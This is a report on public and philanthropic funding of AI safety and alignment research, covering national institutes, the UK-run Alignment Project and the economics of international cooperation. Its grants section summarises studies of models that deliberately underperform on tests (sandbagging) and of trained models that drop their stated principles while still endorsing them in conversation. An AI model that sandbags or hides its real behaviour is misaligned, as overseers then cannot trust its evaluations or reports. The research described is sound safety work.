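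A bill that the House science committee approved unanimously in June 2026 would authorise $20 million a year for the centre from fiscal 2027 to 2032. Reports that Congress would give it $100 million a year are wrong, or at least premature. Obernolte, who also sponsored this bill, called $20 million insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it. He admitted that nobody could yet say how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure and promised to work on it later.

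An authorisation is also only permission to spend. Congress must appropriate the money separately each year, and it often appropriates less than it authorised. Even if it appropriated the full $20 million every year, the centre would receive $120 million over six years, less than Coefficient Giving committed to Resolution in a single grant.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $81 billion for all the departments and agencies the bill covers. Its summary groups AI with quantum information science and weather research as fields in which NIST and the National Science Foundation (NSF) can enhance American competitiveness. Money that Congress provides for competitiveness may pay for some safety research, but it doesn't have to.

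The government hired a director for the centre in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and NIST's head is now also the centre's acting director. The centre then stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes these events.

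The halt in publication may matter more than the size of the budget. If the centre's staff still test models but share the results only within the government, officials can act on them, but a researcher in Toronto or a company choosing a model learns nothing, and the spillovers that justify public funding mostly disappear. Withholding a particular result can be justified, for example if it explains how to carry out a cyber attack. The Associated Press found no public explanation of that kind from the centre for stopping publication altogether.

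NSF funds safety research through ordinary peer-reviewed grants. Its most direct effort was Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which made its first awards, worth $10.9 million, in 2023, partly with money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Applicants had to explain how they would establish that a whole system met its safety requirements, even in conditions unlike those in its training, and a high average test score was not enough. NSF now describes its AI spending more broadly. In *Super Intelligence*, it calls itself a major federal funder of AI and lists its aims as new discoveries, a trained workforce and economic competitiveness.

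DARPA's interest in safety research is military, because an army that relies on AI to recognise vehicles needs to know whether an enemy can fool the system. In 2019 it began a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception to develop defences against such attacks. Another programme, AI Quantified, aims to develop mathematical ways to predict when an AI system will have a given ability and when it won't. These methods would also help civilian evaluators, who cannot yet rule out that a system has a dangerous ability. DARPA also funds universities through AI Forge, but the awards last one year, which is short for a doctoral student who needs five years of support.

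The White House can also redirect research funding without asking Congress. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to develop cybersecurity standards and ways of evaluating advanced AI, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's summary, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* reports that, under the order, the White House budget office reviews whether agencies can steer existing grant money towards using AI to detect vulnerabilities. Any money redirected this way would increase funding for AI security but reduce funding for other research by the same amount.

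### Other governments

Most other governments announced a sum when they founded an institute, but the institute's current spending may differ. Canada's 2024 federal budget set aside C$50 million over five years for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, out of a C$2.4 billion package for AI. The institute funds academics through CIFAR, a Canadian research charity, and government scientists at the National Research Council. Australia committed A$29.9 million to a new institute in its National AI Plan of December 2025.

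Singapore's Digital Trust Centre, at Nanyang Technological University, opened in 2022 with S$50 million and became the country's AI safety institute in 2024. The S$50 million also covers privacy technology, so it overstates what Singapore set aside for AI safety.

India is the clearest example of how small safety's share of a national AI programme can be. The IndiaAI Mission, which the government approved in 2024, has about ₹104 billion over five years, largely for computing power and start-ups. Its "Safe and Trusted AI" part has ₹205 million (about $2.4 million), or 0.2% of the total, which is enough for a handful of university projects. India's AI safety institute gives work to universities across the country instead of building a large laboratory of its own, so it can start cheaply but will have little capacity to test frontier models.

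The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models, so it needs evaluations that would stand up in a dispute with a developer. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with these evaluations, covering risks such as loss of control and cyber attacks. The EU's research programme, Horizon Europe, separately funds academic work on trustworthy AI, so the €9 million is not Europe's whole budget for safety research.

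Japan's institute is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, and South Korea's is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute. Both can draw on the staff and machines of a much larger body, so a separate budget line, where there is one, understates their resources. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents China abroad, is a looser network of universities and laboratories that have their own sources of money. Adding up Chinese public spending would mean finding the safety projects in each of them. UK Research and Innovation and NSF present the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

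### The sums side by side

The amounts below are in national currencies and cover different periods, so they can't simply be added.

| Body or programme | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, 2025 Spending Review | £240 million | Probably 2026–27 to 2029–30 | Research and testing |
| UK AI Security Institute, October 2026 Budget | £120 million extra | No years in the announcement | Testing, research and technical standards |
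| UK Challenge Fund | £5 million | From 2025 | Grants for research on AI security |
| UK Safeguarded AI (ARIA) | £59 million | From 2024 | Research |
| UK National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | No years in the announcement | Defence against biological threats |
| UK Cyber Shield and vulnerability centre | £130 million | No years in the announcement | Cyber defence |
| US centre at NIST | Up to $10 million | Fiscal 2026 | Testing and standards |
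| US centre, House committee's bill | $20 million a year | Fiscal 2027 to 2032 | Authorisation only |
| US Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (NSF) | $10.9 million | First awards, 2023 | Research |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million | Five years from 2024 budget | Research and testing |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million | From December 2025 plan | Founding the institute |
| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | S$50 million | From 2022 | Research, including on privacy |
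| India's "Safe and Trusted AI" programme | ₹205 million | Five years from 2024 | Research and tools |
| EU AI Office, technical assistance | About €9 million | 2025 tender | Testing to enforce the AI Act |

UK AISI has far more money than any other institute in the table. But the table is not a reliable ranking of countries, because the American entries leave out DARPA and most of NSF, and a country that funds safety research through its universities will appear to spend less than one that founds an institute.

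### What happens when the government changes?

Neither UK AISI nor its American counterpart, CAISI, has a law of its own, so on paper they are about equally easy to abolish. A British minister could merge UK AISI into another part of the department, and an American commerce secretary could do much the same with CAISI. Yet UK AISI has survived a change of governing party in 2024 and a change of Chancellor since the 2025 Spending Review, and its budget has grown. CAISI, by contrast, has lost two directors in one year under the same president.

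Part of the explanation is how long each budget lasts. UK AISI knows roughly how much funding it will have until 2030 when it offers a researcher a job. CAISSI depends on a yearly vote, which makes it harder to compete for staff with companies that already pay far more. British plans could also change. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) refers to another upcoming spending review, and a new government could hold its own and cut funding for the later years.

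Politics probably matters more than how long the budget runs. British ministers of both main parties have treated the institute as a national achievement, while Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The new Super Intelligence Force reports directly to him and his chief of staff, and its stated task is to keep the United States ahead in AI. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the White House will soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, but a better-funded centre would be of little use to other countries if it couldn't publish unwelcome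 results.

The House bill would solve only part of this problem. If it became law, a president could no longer close the centre by order, and the centre would have a mandate from both parties. But Congress could still underfund it, and the administration would still choose who runs it. The centre could also continue to leave its evaluations unpublished unless the final law required it to publish them.

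ARIA is the best protected of the British funders. Parliament created it by law in 2022 and barred ministers from dissolving it for its first ten years. Its programme directors, not ministers, choose the projects. But the law doesn't protect individual programmes, so ARIA's leadership could end Safeguarded AI at any time if it lost interest. NSF was also created by law, and Congress can defend it, as it defended NIST by rejecting the 43% cut that Almeida says the administration had proposed. But an administration can change which subjects NSF invites researchers to work on.

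The AI Act protects the EU's AI Office in a different way, by giving it duties that the Commission cannot remove without the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. Getting that agreement is slower than reorganising a ministry, but it is possible, as amendments delaying other parts of the Act took effect in July 2026.

Industry support also helps. OpenAI has asked American policymakers to give CAISSI more money, and techUK had asked for the increase that UK AISI received. Companies may prefer one competent government tester to many regulators with different demands, and a favourable result from a respected institute is valuable to them. But an institute that relies on developers for both model access and political support has reason not to upset them.

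## How does a public grant programme for alignment research work?

Some AI companies both call for more public safety research and help pay for it. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and the cloud computing company Amazon Web Services (AWS) support the Alignment Project, alongside public bodies from the UK, Canada and Australia and several philanthropies and investors. UK AISI runs the project and has published most of its rules, so outsiders can follow its funding and decisions fairly closely.

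### Where the £27 million came from

The fund opened on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists the first partners, including the Canadian AI Safety Institute, CIFAR, ARIA, UK Research and Innovation, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, AWS and Anthropic. The sum was large for the field at the time. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put it at about $20 million, compared with the roughly $12 million that Coefficient Giving gave to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The $168 million that Coefficient Giving reports for the same year covers a much broader category.

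By February 2026 the total had grown by £12 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, nearly half the increase and about a fifth of the whole fund. Microsoft, Australia's industry department and three philanthropies and investment funds joined at the same time, but the announcements do not break down the other £6.4 million.

AWS offered up to £5 million in computing credits. It is unclear whether the original £15 million includes these credits, so the cash available at launch may have been closer to £10 million. The announcements also give no figures for contributions from Britain, Canada or Australia, so nobody outside the coalition can work out how much of the programme's funding is public.

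Applicants fill in one form, but the funding partners do not simply pool their money. Each may score applications by its own criteria and offer its own terms, and only some support companies.

### From 800 applications to 60 grants

UK AISI asked for proposals on two problems set out in its *Our priority research areas*. One is how to stop an AI system from doing something dangerous even if it tries to, which researchers call control. The other is how to build a system that does not try to do anything dangerous. Anyone at a university, non-profit or company in any country could apply, and UK AISI offered to find hosts for independent researchers.

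Applicants first sent in a short outline. UK AISI's researchers judged whether it was relevant, feasible, original and likely to be useful in practice, and whether the team could carry it out. Each shortlisted applicant then spent three or four weeks improving the plan and budget with one of these researchers, called a research sponsor. Sponsors could not sit on the panel that assessed the final applications, because they might have argued for projects they had helped to write. A selection board made the decisions, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025).

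UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, a success rate of about 7.5%. The funded projects are in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The published criteria include no national quotas.

Keeping sponsors off the final panel protected only a small part of the process. At least 699 of the 740 or more unsuccessful applications failed at the first stage, where UK AISI's own researchers assessed them. The timetable in the AI Security Institute's *How to apply* gave them just one week between the deadline and the shortlist. Reading 800 outlines for half an hour each would take ten people a full working week. A quick first reading is normal when a scheme is this popular, but it favours ideas the readers already understand.

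The average grant was about £450,000, so the original £15 million would have paid for 33 projects, and the later contributions paid for about 27 more. Funding the other 41 shortlisted projects would have cost roughly another £18 million. Some of them presumably failed on merit, since an application had to pass all five criteria. UK AISI has not said how many it would have funded with more money.

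### What the grantees receive

Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and cover all the costs that UK AISI considers eligible, such as wages, software and travel. Grantees may not spend the money on lobbying or on equipment that will have most of its useful life left when the project ends. UK AISI pays grantees monthly in arrears, once they have reported progress. A university can easily wait a month for its money, but a non-profit with two employees may struggle to pay them in the meantime. UK AISI makes advance payments only in exceptional cases.

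Grantees can also get computing credits and advice from UK AISI's researchers, typically in a monthly call. The advice is probably most useful to people from other fields, such as an economist who understands incentives but has never trained a model. Companies may receive venture capital instead of a grant, in return for shares.

Researchers own what they invent, but the Alignment Project gets a free worldwide licence to use it and can license it to others. This term suits a public programme well, because a useful method can spread even if its inventor would prefer to charge for it. The rules on publication are weaker. The AI Security Institute told applicants that any restrictions would depend on the funder and the type of project. Unpublished research brings few benefits to others, so it would have been better to guarantee academics and non-profits the right to publish, with an exception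 for results that would help an attacker.

### What three of the projects are trying to find out

LawZero's Scientist AI, the system with separate components for proposing and checking hypotheses, is one of the 60 projects. Among other things, LawZero is studying whether a model can learn from the web without picking up people's worst behaviour there. It hopes that a model will be less likely to pick up that behaviour if it can tell fact from opinion.

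Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying how training works. During training, a procedure called an optimiser adjusts a model's internal numbers step by step. Many different sets of numbers can perform well, and researchers find it hard to predict which one today's optimisers will reach. This matters for safety if some of those sets produce a model that behaves well in training but badly elsewhere. Silverstein helped develop an optimiser called Energy Conserving Descent, whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The project will test it at a larger scale and examine whether researchers can use it to steer training towards aligned models.

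Silverstein was already working on these ideas with other funding before UK AISI announced the grants. *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (2026) appeared a month earlier, in January, and credits support from the Simons Foundation's programmes. The new grant may pay for bigger experiments.

The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris lead the third project, which applies the economics of incentives to AI. Their first paper, *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026), written with Andrew Koh, examines how much a developer can learn from tests when it knows neither what a model can do nor what the model is trying to achieve. In this setting, a capable model can fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, but an incapable one cannot pass.

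In the simplest examples, the best action is a number θ and the model chooses an action a. The person's loss is (a − θ)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The model acts as if its loss were (a − θ − b)², where b is its bias. The two losses are the same when b is zero, but if b is 3, the model aims 3 too high.

Suppose a developer uses test results to decide how much freedom to give a model. If more capable models are also less biased, the developer can give more freedom to those that pass harder tests. A weak, biased model cannot pass them, and a capable one gains nothing by underperforming. The economists show that the developer then does as well as if it had known each model's abilities and bias. But if more capable models are more biased, the developer will want to restrict them more tightly, so they will deliberately underperform. The tests are then useless for this purpose,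 and the best policy is to give every model the same permissions.

The paper is preliminary, and the economists describe its setting as oversimplified. Its mathematics also depends on models pursuing consistent goals, which real models may not do. The paper still seems right on the practical point that a developer relying on tests before release needs some reason to believe that its more capable models are not also its worst-aligned ones.

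### The first results

Another early paper, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), which the Alignment Project funded with Coefficient Giving, has a more discouraging result. Developers cannot show a model how to behave in every situation it will meet. One proposed solution is alignment midtraining, in which a model learns from many documents about its intended principles before it practises particular tasks. The researchers tested how well this works on models with up to 110 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

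The researchers invented a task in which a model sends ships on trading runs. The model first learned from documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules even when this costs more. It then practised on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the cheapest choice pointed to the same ship. When the charter and the cheapest choice later conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers repeated the experiment with 164 of the examples, or 2%, changed to favour profit, and the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation it still recited and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a tester who only asked about its principles would have missed the change.

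Midtraining also had a limited effect on rules that the models read about but never practised, raising compliance from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The fictional task makes the experiment easy to control, but Baines and colleagues note that AI companies may use better versions of the technique than the published ones. They ask for more openness about what the companies do.

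Some related papers come from outside the Alignment Project. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) is a theoretical study of debate, a method in which AI systems argue with each other to help a weaker judge find the right answer. It acknowledges Australia's industry department and the Australian AI Safety Institute, both connected to the coalition, but does not mention the Alignment Project. It cites the paper by Bergemann and colleagues, which came out the same month, so at least some of the programme's research is reaching others quickly.

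A few papers after seven months are very little evidence about the programme as a whole. Its rules recommend grants of up to two years, so some projects could continue into 2028. Even then, counting papers would not show what the money achieved, because some of the work might have happened anyway. UK AISI could measure this better by comparing the funded projects with the 41 that narrowly missed out, as economists did for the Czech subsidy programme. With 101 projects, the comparison would detect only a large effect. Grantees must submit a final report, but the rules do not require UK AISI to publish it.

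### Smaller grants and narrower questions

UK AISI's first grants, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, were smaller. They gave 20 projects up to £200,000 each to study risks to infrastructure and public services, according to the institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*. Its second scheme, the £5 million Challenge Fund, followed in March 2025.

The Challenge Fund offers grants of between £50,000 and £200,000, so it can pay for between 25 and 100 projects. It concentrates on four security problems but accepts other ideas, and only universities and non-profits can apply. The schedule in the AI Security Institute's *Grants* implies a decision within about ten weeks. One of the fund's criteria is that the research would not happen without the grant. The Alignment Project has no such criterion, although applicants must explain why they need the money. Given the evidence on crowding out, the Challenge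 Fund's rule is sensible, but hard to enforce because applicants know much better than reviewers what they would do without a grant.

NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme was narrower, since every proposal had to address the safety of a whole system. This shared standard makes projects easier to compare, but it would probably have excluded the economists, who do not study any particular system. The first awards came to less than a third of the Alignment Project's total. NSF's partner was Coefficient Giving, which does not sell AI models, so the programme avoided the most obvious conflict of interest. But Coefficient Giving provides so much of the field's money that it can still strongly influence which questions researchers pursue.

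It is reasonable for an alignment grant programme to fund a broad range of approaches, because nobody knows which will work. A narrower call for proposals suits a funder that needs a particular tool, such as a test for an agency to use next year.

The length of a grant affects who can use it. UK AISI recommends four to six months for the projects it funds directly, and six to 24 months for the programme overall. Short grants let a funder react quickly when models change. But it can take months to hire a researcher, so a four-month grant mostly suits an existing team. UK AISI allows extra time for hiring and will pay doctoral students who work on a project, but it will not fund a full four-year doctorate, which is a serious weakness if the field's main shortage is people.

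Computing credits help with experiments that a university could not otherwise afford, and they may cost the provider less than their stated value. They can't be used to pay wages, though, and they are of little use to a theorist. A prize, which the Alignment Project does not offer, might suit some of the theory better, because other mathematicians can check a proof. But it would pay nothing until someone succeeded, so it would attract mainly people who already had a salary.

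### Should AI companies pay for research on their own products?

OpenAI provides about a fifth of a fund for studying how systems like its own might go wrong. Anthropic, Microsoft and AWS also have a commercial interest in the findings. Even if nobody asks them to, researchers who hope for another grant may avoid questions that could embarrass these companies.

OpenAI replies in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not influence the selection process and only increases the number of projects the fund can support. The timing supports this, since applications had closed five months before OpenAI's announcement and applicants are unlikely to have written their proposals to please it. The timing argument does not apply to Anthropic and AWS, which were partners from the start.

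The programme's rules allow each funder to score applications by its own criteria, so a company could influence the programme by paying only for projects it liked. There is no evidence that any company has done this, but the grant announcement does not list which funder pays for each project.

Some of the project's advisers also have ties to AI companies or grant recipients. Transformer points out that Zico Kolter, one of the expert advisers, sits on OpenAI's board. Another adviser, Sydney Levine, works at Google DeepMind, as does Koh, one of the economists with a grant. Yoshua Bengio advises the project, and his own non-profit received money from it. The advisers guide the research focus, while a separate panel and board handle applications. The AI Security Institute told applicants that it considers conflicts of interest from the first stage, but did not explain what people with a conflict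 must do. The field is too small to exclude everyone with a connection, but the institute could easily publish a list of who stepped aside from which decisions.

The midtraining study casts doubt on a prominent method for aligning models, which is some evidence that company money has not deterred the programme from funding critical research. The choice of topics is a bigger worry. OpenAI argues that companies are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, and that outsiders should explore more conceptual ideas. Outsiders are good at conceptual work, but a fund that followed this advice closely would leave companies to examine their own systems, where independence matters most. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* offers grantees credits for using commercial models, which give much less access than a right to inspect the models' internals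 would.

Public selection is still better than leaving the choice to the industry. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading developers, announced more than $5 million for 11 grantees in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Those grants pay for useful work, including monitors that try to catch AI agents scheming against their users. In the Alignment Project, however, government researchers produce the shortlist, and a company that dislikes a proposal cannot easily stop another funder from supporting it.

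### The second round that did not happen

When UK AISI announced the 60 grants in February 2026, it promised to open a second round that summer. The promise was still on its website in March. By August, UK AISI had replaced it, without giving a reason, with a statement that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026 but expected to offer other academic grants.

The plans most likely changed because the people who ran the programme left. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist when the project began, is now a co-founder and the chief scientist of Resolution, according to 80,000 Hours. According to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts*, the project's head of strategy and operations also co-founded Resolution, and other members of the institute's alignment team joined them. Resolution started around June, which fits the change in plans, but UK AISI has not confirmed the connection.

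The institute is getting another £120 million, so lack of money is now a less convincing explanation. The Straits Times report on the increase mentions no new alignment grants. Resolution's grants will be privately funded, so they do not replace a public programme.

The uncertainty is a problem for researchers. UK AISI had told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their proposals for a later round, and a professor with a one-year grant now has to look elsewhere for funding to keep a team together. Because of the departures, current grantees may also have lost some of the expert advice they were promised. Research councils are slower and less specialised, but they run similar competitions year after year and can carry on when a few people leave. A government that wants alignment research to last could have a specialist institute set the research questions and advise grantees, and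 have a research council run the grants.

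## What would countries gain by funding this research together?

The Alignment Project uses public money from the UK, Canada and Australia, but researchers anywhere can read the papers it pays for, including those whose governments gave nothing. Free riding is harder to stop between countries than within one, as Scott Barrett, then an economist at Johns Hopkins University, explains in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). No world government can tax states to pay for a public good the way a state can tax its citizens, so any joint fund depends on countries choosing to join and stay.

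### Why each country stops too early

Suppose that spending a total of G million dollars on alignment research brings the world a benefit of 100 ln G million dollars, where ln is the natural logarithm. Raising total spending by 1% then always adds about $1 million of benefit, so the early dollars do much more good than the later ones.

If all countries decided together, they would keep adding money until an extra dollar brought only a dollar of benefit. The extra benefit per dollar is 100/G, which equals 1 when G is 100, so they would spend $100 million.

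A country that decides alone counts only its own share of the benefit. If it receives a quarter, an extra dollar is worth 25/G dollars to it when total spending is G million dollars, so it stops at $25 million. Suppose five other countries receive 15% each. Any of them would spend $15 million if nobody else paid, but once the total is $25 million, another dollar would bring it only 60 cents, so none of the five adds anything.

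| | Pays, deciding alone | Benefit minus cost | Pays, under a joint fund | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country with 25% of the benefit | $25 million | $55.5 million | $25 million | $90.1 million |
| Each of five countries with 15% | Nothing | $48.3 million | $15 million | $54.1 million |
| All six together | $25 million | $296.9 million | $100 million | $360.5 million |

Under the joint fund in the table, each country pays in proportion to its benefit, and all six end up better off. The largest country gains the most, almost $35 million, because it pays what it would have paid anyway and the others add $75 million.

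Such a fund is hard to sustain. If one of the smaller countries left and the rest kept paying, the total would fall to $85 million. The country that left would save $15 million and lose only about $2.4 million of benefit. The others could threaten to stop paying too, but $85 million is the best total for the five that remain, so carrying out the threat would leave them worse off. Barrett argues that this problem generally gets worse as more countries join, which is a reason to start with a few countries that have a lot to gain.

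Uncoordinated gifts may also fail to increase total funding. If a smaller country gave $10 million on its own, the largest country could cut its spending to $15 million, and the world would have no more research than before. A gift is more likely to increase the total if the other funders have already committed their money.

The example leaves out benefits that a country can keep for itself, such as prestige or experts who can advise its own regulators. In the model, the country with the most at stake pays the most, but Britain actually gives its institute far more than the United States gives its own. These national benefits probably explain the difference, and they make free riding less severe than in the table.

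But even a project whose benefits far exceed its costs can be underfunded. According to Barrett, the campaign to eradicate smallpox took about $100 million in international assistance over roughly ten years. Eradication was worth about $1.35 billion a year to the world, including $150 million a year to the United States, which could have paid for all of this assistance and recovered the money within a year. Instead, about a third of the money came from compulsory contributions by members of the World Health Organization, voluntary contributions were small, and the campaign nearly failed.

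### Total effort, best effort and weakest link

How countries should cooperate depends on how their separate efforts combine. For some public goods, only the total matters. Cutting a tonne of greenhouse gas emissions helps the climate equally whether Chile or Norway does it. For others, such as the knowledge of how to make a vaccine, the best single effort is enough. Still others are limited by the weakest effort, as when eradicating a disease requires every country to eliminate it. Barrett calls these summation, best shot and weakest link goods.

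An alignment method is most like a vaccine. An American charity paid for research on both polio vaccines, mainly to protect American children, and doctors now use them around the world. Barrett's *Why cooperate?* describes such goods as ones that a single state or a small group can supply. One country may pay for everything if its own benefit exceeds the cost. If no country's benefit is that large, several have to share the cost, as European governments did for the particle physics laboratory CERN.

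The comparison with a vaccine has limits, because alignment may need many methods, and new ones as models change. Nobody knows in advance which projects will succeed. Suppose each project has a 5% chance of finding a method that works, and that the projects succeed or fail independently. A country that funds 20 of them has a 64% chance of at least one success. Three such countries, funding 60 between them, have a 95% chance. This improvement depends on backing different ideas, since 60 versions of the same idea would tend to fail together. Countries would therefore gain from choosing a varied set of alignment projects together and publishing the results, which a few of them can do without waiting for the rest.

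Shared test results depend more on total effort. A British test of whether a model can break into computers and a Korean test of its medical advice both add to what everyone knows about the model, but each country is tempted to leave the testing to others, as in the worked example. The testers also need comparable methods, which are easier to arrange. Barrett notes that once most countries use a standard, the rest usually want to adopt it too, so nobody has to enforce it. However, countries may settle on a poor standard and then find it hard to leave. They therefore need to agree on who will test what, as well as on a common way to report the results.

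Safe deployment everywhere is closer to a weakest-link good. If a company in one country releases an agent that attacks computer networks, networks in other countries are at risk too. Blomquist and colleagues compare this with disease control and suggest giving priority to basic safety skills and monitoring wherever people develop or deploy AI. The comparison isn't exact, since a weak model in a badly regulated country can do less damage than a frontier model in a well-regulated one. Even so, another $50 million for research in London would not help a country that has nobody to apply the results.

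Such a country needs money and training, and perhaps a reason to accept them. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, is a good precedent. Under amendments agreed in 1990, developing countries received compensation for the extra cost of complying, and those that stayed out faced trade restrictions. Barrett credits this combination with persuading developing countries to join.

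He also expects governments to underspend on preventing weakest-link disasters. A country that works to prevent bioterrorism gets only a fraction of the world's benefit from prevention, and it cannot count on other countries to stop an attack. It therefore tends to spend on limiting the damage at home, for example by stockpiling vaccines. The emphasis on defence in Britain's October 2026 Budget fits this pattern, although the attacks in the news that month explain it at least as well.

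### What sharing adds in practice

Few institutes can afford to test everything. India's small "Safe and Trusted AI" programme could do little on each topic if it had to cover cyber attacks, biological weapons and deception as well as problems specific to India. If it can rely on British results for cyber attacks, it can spend its money on studying how models behave in Hindi or Tamil, which British testers are badly placed to do. Both countries gain from specialising, because designing and running a good test costs far more than reading the result.

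Countries would probably gain most from working together on testing models in different languages. A model that learned to refuse dangerous requests mainly from English examples may comply with the same requests in Swahili. A British tester reading English translations of the answers would catch some of these failures but miss others, such as advice that sounds sensible but breaks local law, or an insult that the translator softened. The tests need fluent speakers who know the country where the model will be used.

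Researchers with good ideas are also spread across more countries than the funding is. The Alignment Project drew applicants from 42 countries. A fund open only to British residents would have had fewer projects to choose from, so open applications benefit the funder as well as the applicants.

Countries would gain less from pooling computing power. Blomquist and colleagues point out that computing power, money and skilled people are not public goods, because whoever uses them leaves less for everyone else. Pooling computing power doesn't add any chips, but it helps when one country has spare machines and another has researchers who need them, or when an experiment is too expensive for any one country. CERN exists because some physics experiments are that expensive, but nobody has yet shown that alignment research needs a single facility on that scale.

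Sharing can also give earlier warning. Barrett describes how the Chinese authorities kept the SARS outbreak secret, so other countries could not prepare, and the disease spread around the world within weeks. China broke no international rule, since the regulations at the time required countries to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever. AI failures may need even faster warnings, because the same model can run in a hundred countries on the same day. A fault that a tester finds in Singapore is then already present in Brazil. However, a country that reports a fault may embarrass one of its own companies, while much of the benefit goes to other countries. Some governments will therefore not report faults unless there is an agreement to do so.

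### What happens when scientific ties break

Good evidence shows that research in one country benefits others. Barrett cites an estimate by Coe, Helpman and Hoffmaister that research in industrial countries raised output in developing countries by about $22 billion in one year, equal to almost half of official aid. The best evidence on what countries would lose without scientific exchange comes from times when politics interrupted it.

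The First World War split scientists into an Allied camp, led by Britain, France and later the United States, and a Central camp, led by Germany. Journals arrived late or not at all, organisers cancelled international conferences, and after the war Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) studied the effect on citations, using data on 8,734 university scientists and 160 leading journals. The share of citations going to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85%, relative to citations of research from home. Citations of enemy research from before the war did not fall in the same way, which suggests that scientists were missing the new papers rather than simply refusing to cite their enemies.

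The economists estimated the effect on output by comparing fields that had depended on enemy research to different degrees. Before the war, 32% of the leading research that American biochemists cited came from the enemy camp, mostly Germany, compared with 6% for American biologists. Both groups lived through the same war in the same country, so a larger fall in output among the biochemists probably reflects the loss of foreign knowledge. After 1914, scientists as dependent on enemy research as the biochemists published about 33% fewer papers a year than scientists as dependent on it as the biologists. For Italian physicists, who depended heavily on the enemy camp, the estimated fall was 55%, compared with a field that relied only on leading research from home.

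The loss of the best research mattered most. Scientists who had relied on the top 1% of papers from the other camp suffered about twice as much as those who had relied on the top 3%. They also produced less work that earned Nobel nominations and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents. The results hold when the economists exclude chemists, many of whom were making weapons, and when they account for the number of deaths in each country.

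These percentages are too high to apply to AI today. A journal from Berlin could not reach Boston in 1917, but a paper posted online now reaches both cities at once, even if their governments don't talk to each other. The study is strong evidence for publishing results where foreigners can read them. It is weaker evidence for joint funding, because countries can fund research separately and still publish the results.

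Recent tensions between the United States and China are a milder test, because scientists could still read each other's papers. NBER's *US-China, STEM Researchers, and Students* describes hostile rhetoric, trade barriers and investigations of Chinese American scientists for suspected spying. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, began asking universities about scientists who had not disclosed foreign support. By July 2021 there were 214 known cases, about 90% involving China.

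The effects reached far beyond those 214 people. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared 35,140 American life scientists who had worked with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 who had worked only with colleagues in other foreign countries. After the investigations began, the first group's publications in the main medical database fell by 2.1% relative to the second group's, and citations of those publications fell by 10.1%. In interviews, scientists said they had lost funding and access to Chinese students, and had become reluctant to begin new projects with Chinese institutions. The pandemic may account for some of the decline, since it disrupted work with China in particular, but the decline had already begun in 2019.

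*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) found a similar effect on students and researchers. Ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes, and the productivity of ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States fell by 8 to 11%. Productivity did not fall in the same way among researchers in China. Jia and colleagues are less sure that China was unharmed, because the fields that suffered most in the United States also grew more slowly in China. Both studies found that the United States harmed its own science. This matters for AI because developers and universities depend on many of the same foreign graduates.

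When a country's research output falls after a political break, the loss of foreign partners may not be the main cause. According to Times Higher Education's *Is collaboration with Russia really declining?*, Russian scientists published 6,265 papers in indexed journals in January 2022 and only 3,282 in January 2024, but the share with a foreign co-author stayed at around 40%. The analysts mainly blame decisions inside Russia, including cuts to departments and the repression of academic freedom. Anyone who simply compared Russian science before and after the invasion of Ukraine would wrongly attribute most of the fall to the loss of foreign partners. The studies of the boycott and of the NIH investigations are more convincing because each has a comparison group that the break affected less.

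### Is "global public good" the right label?

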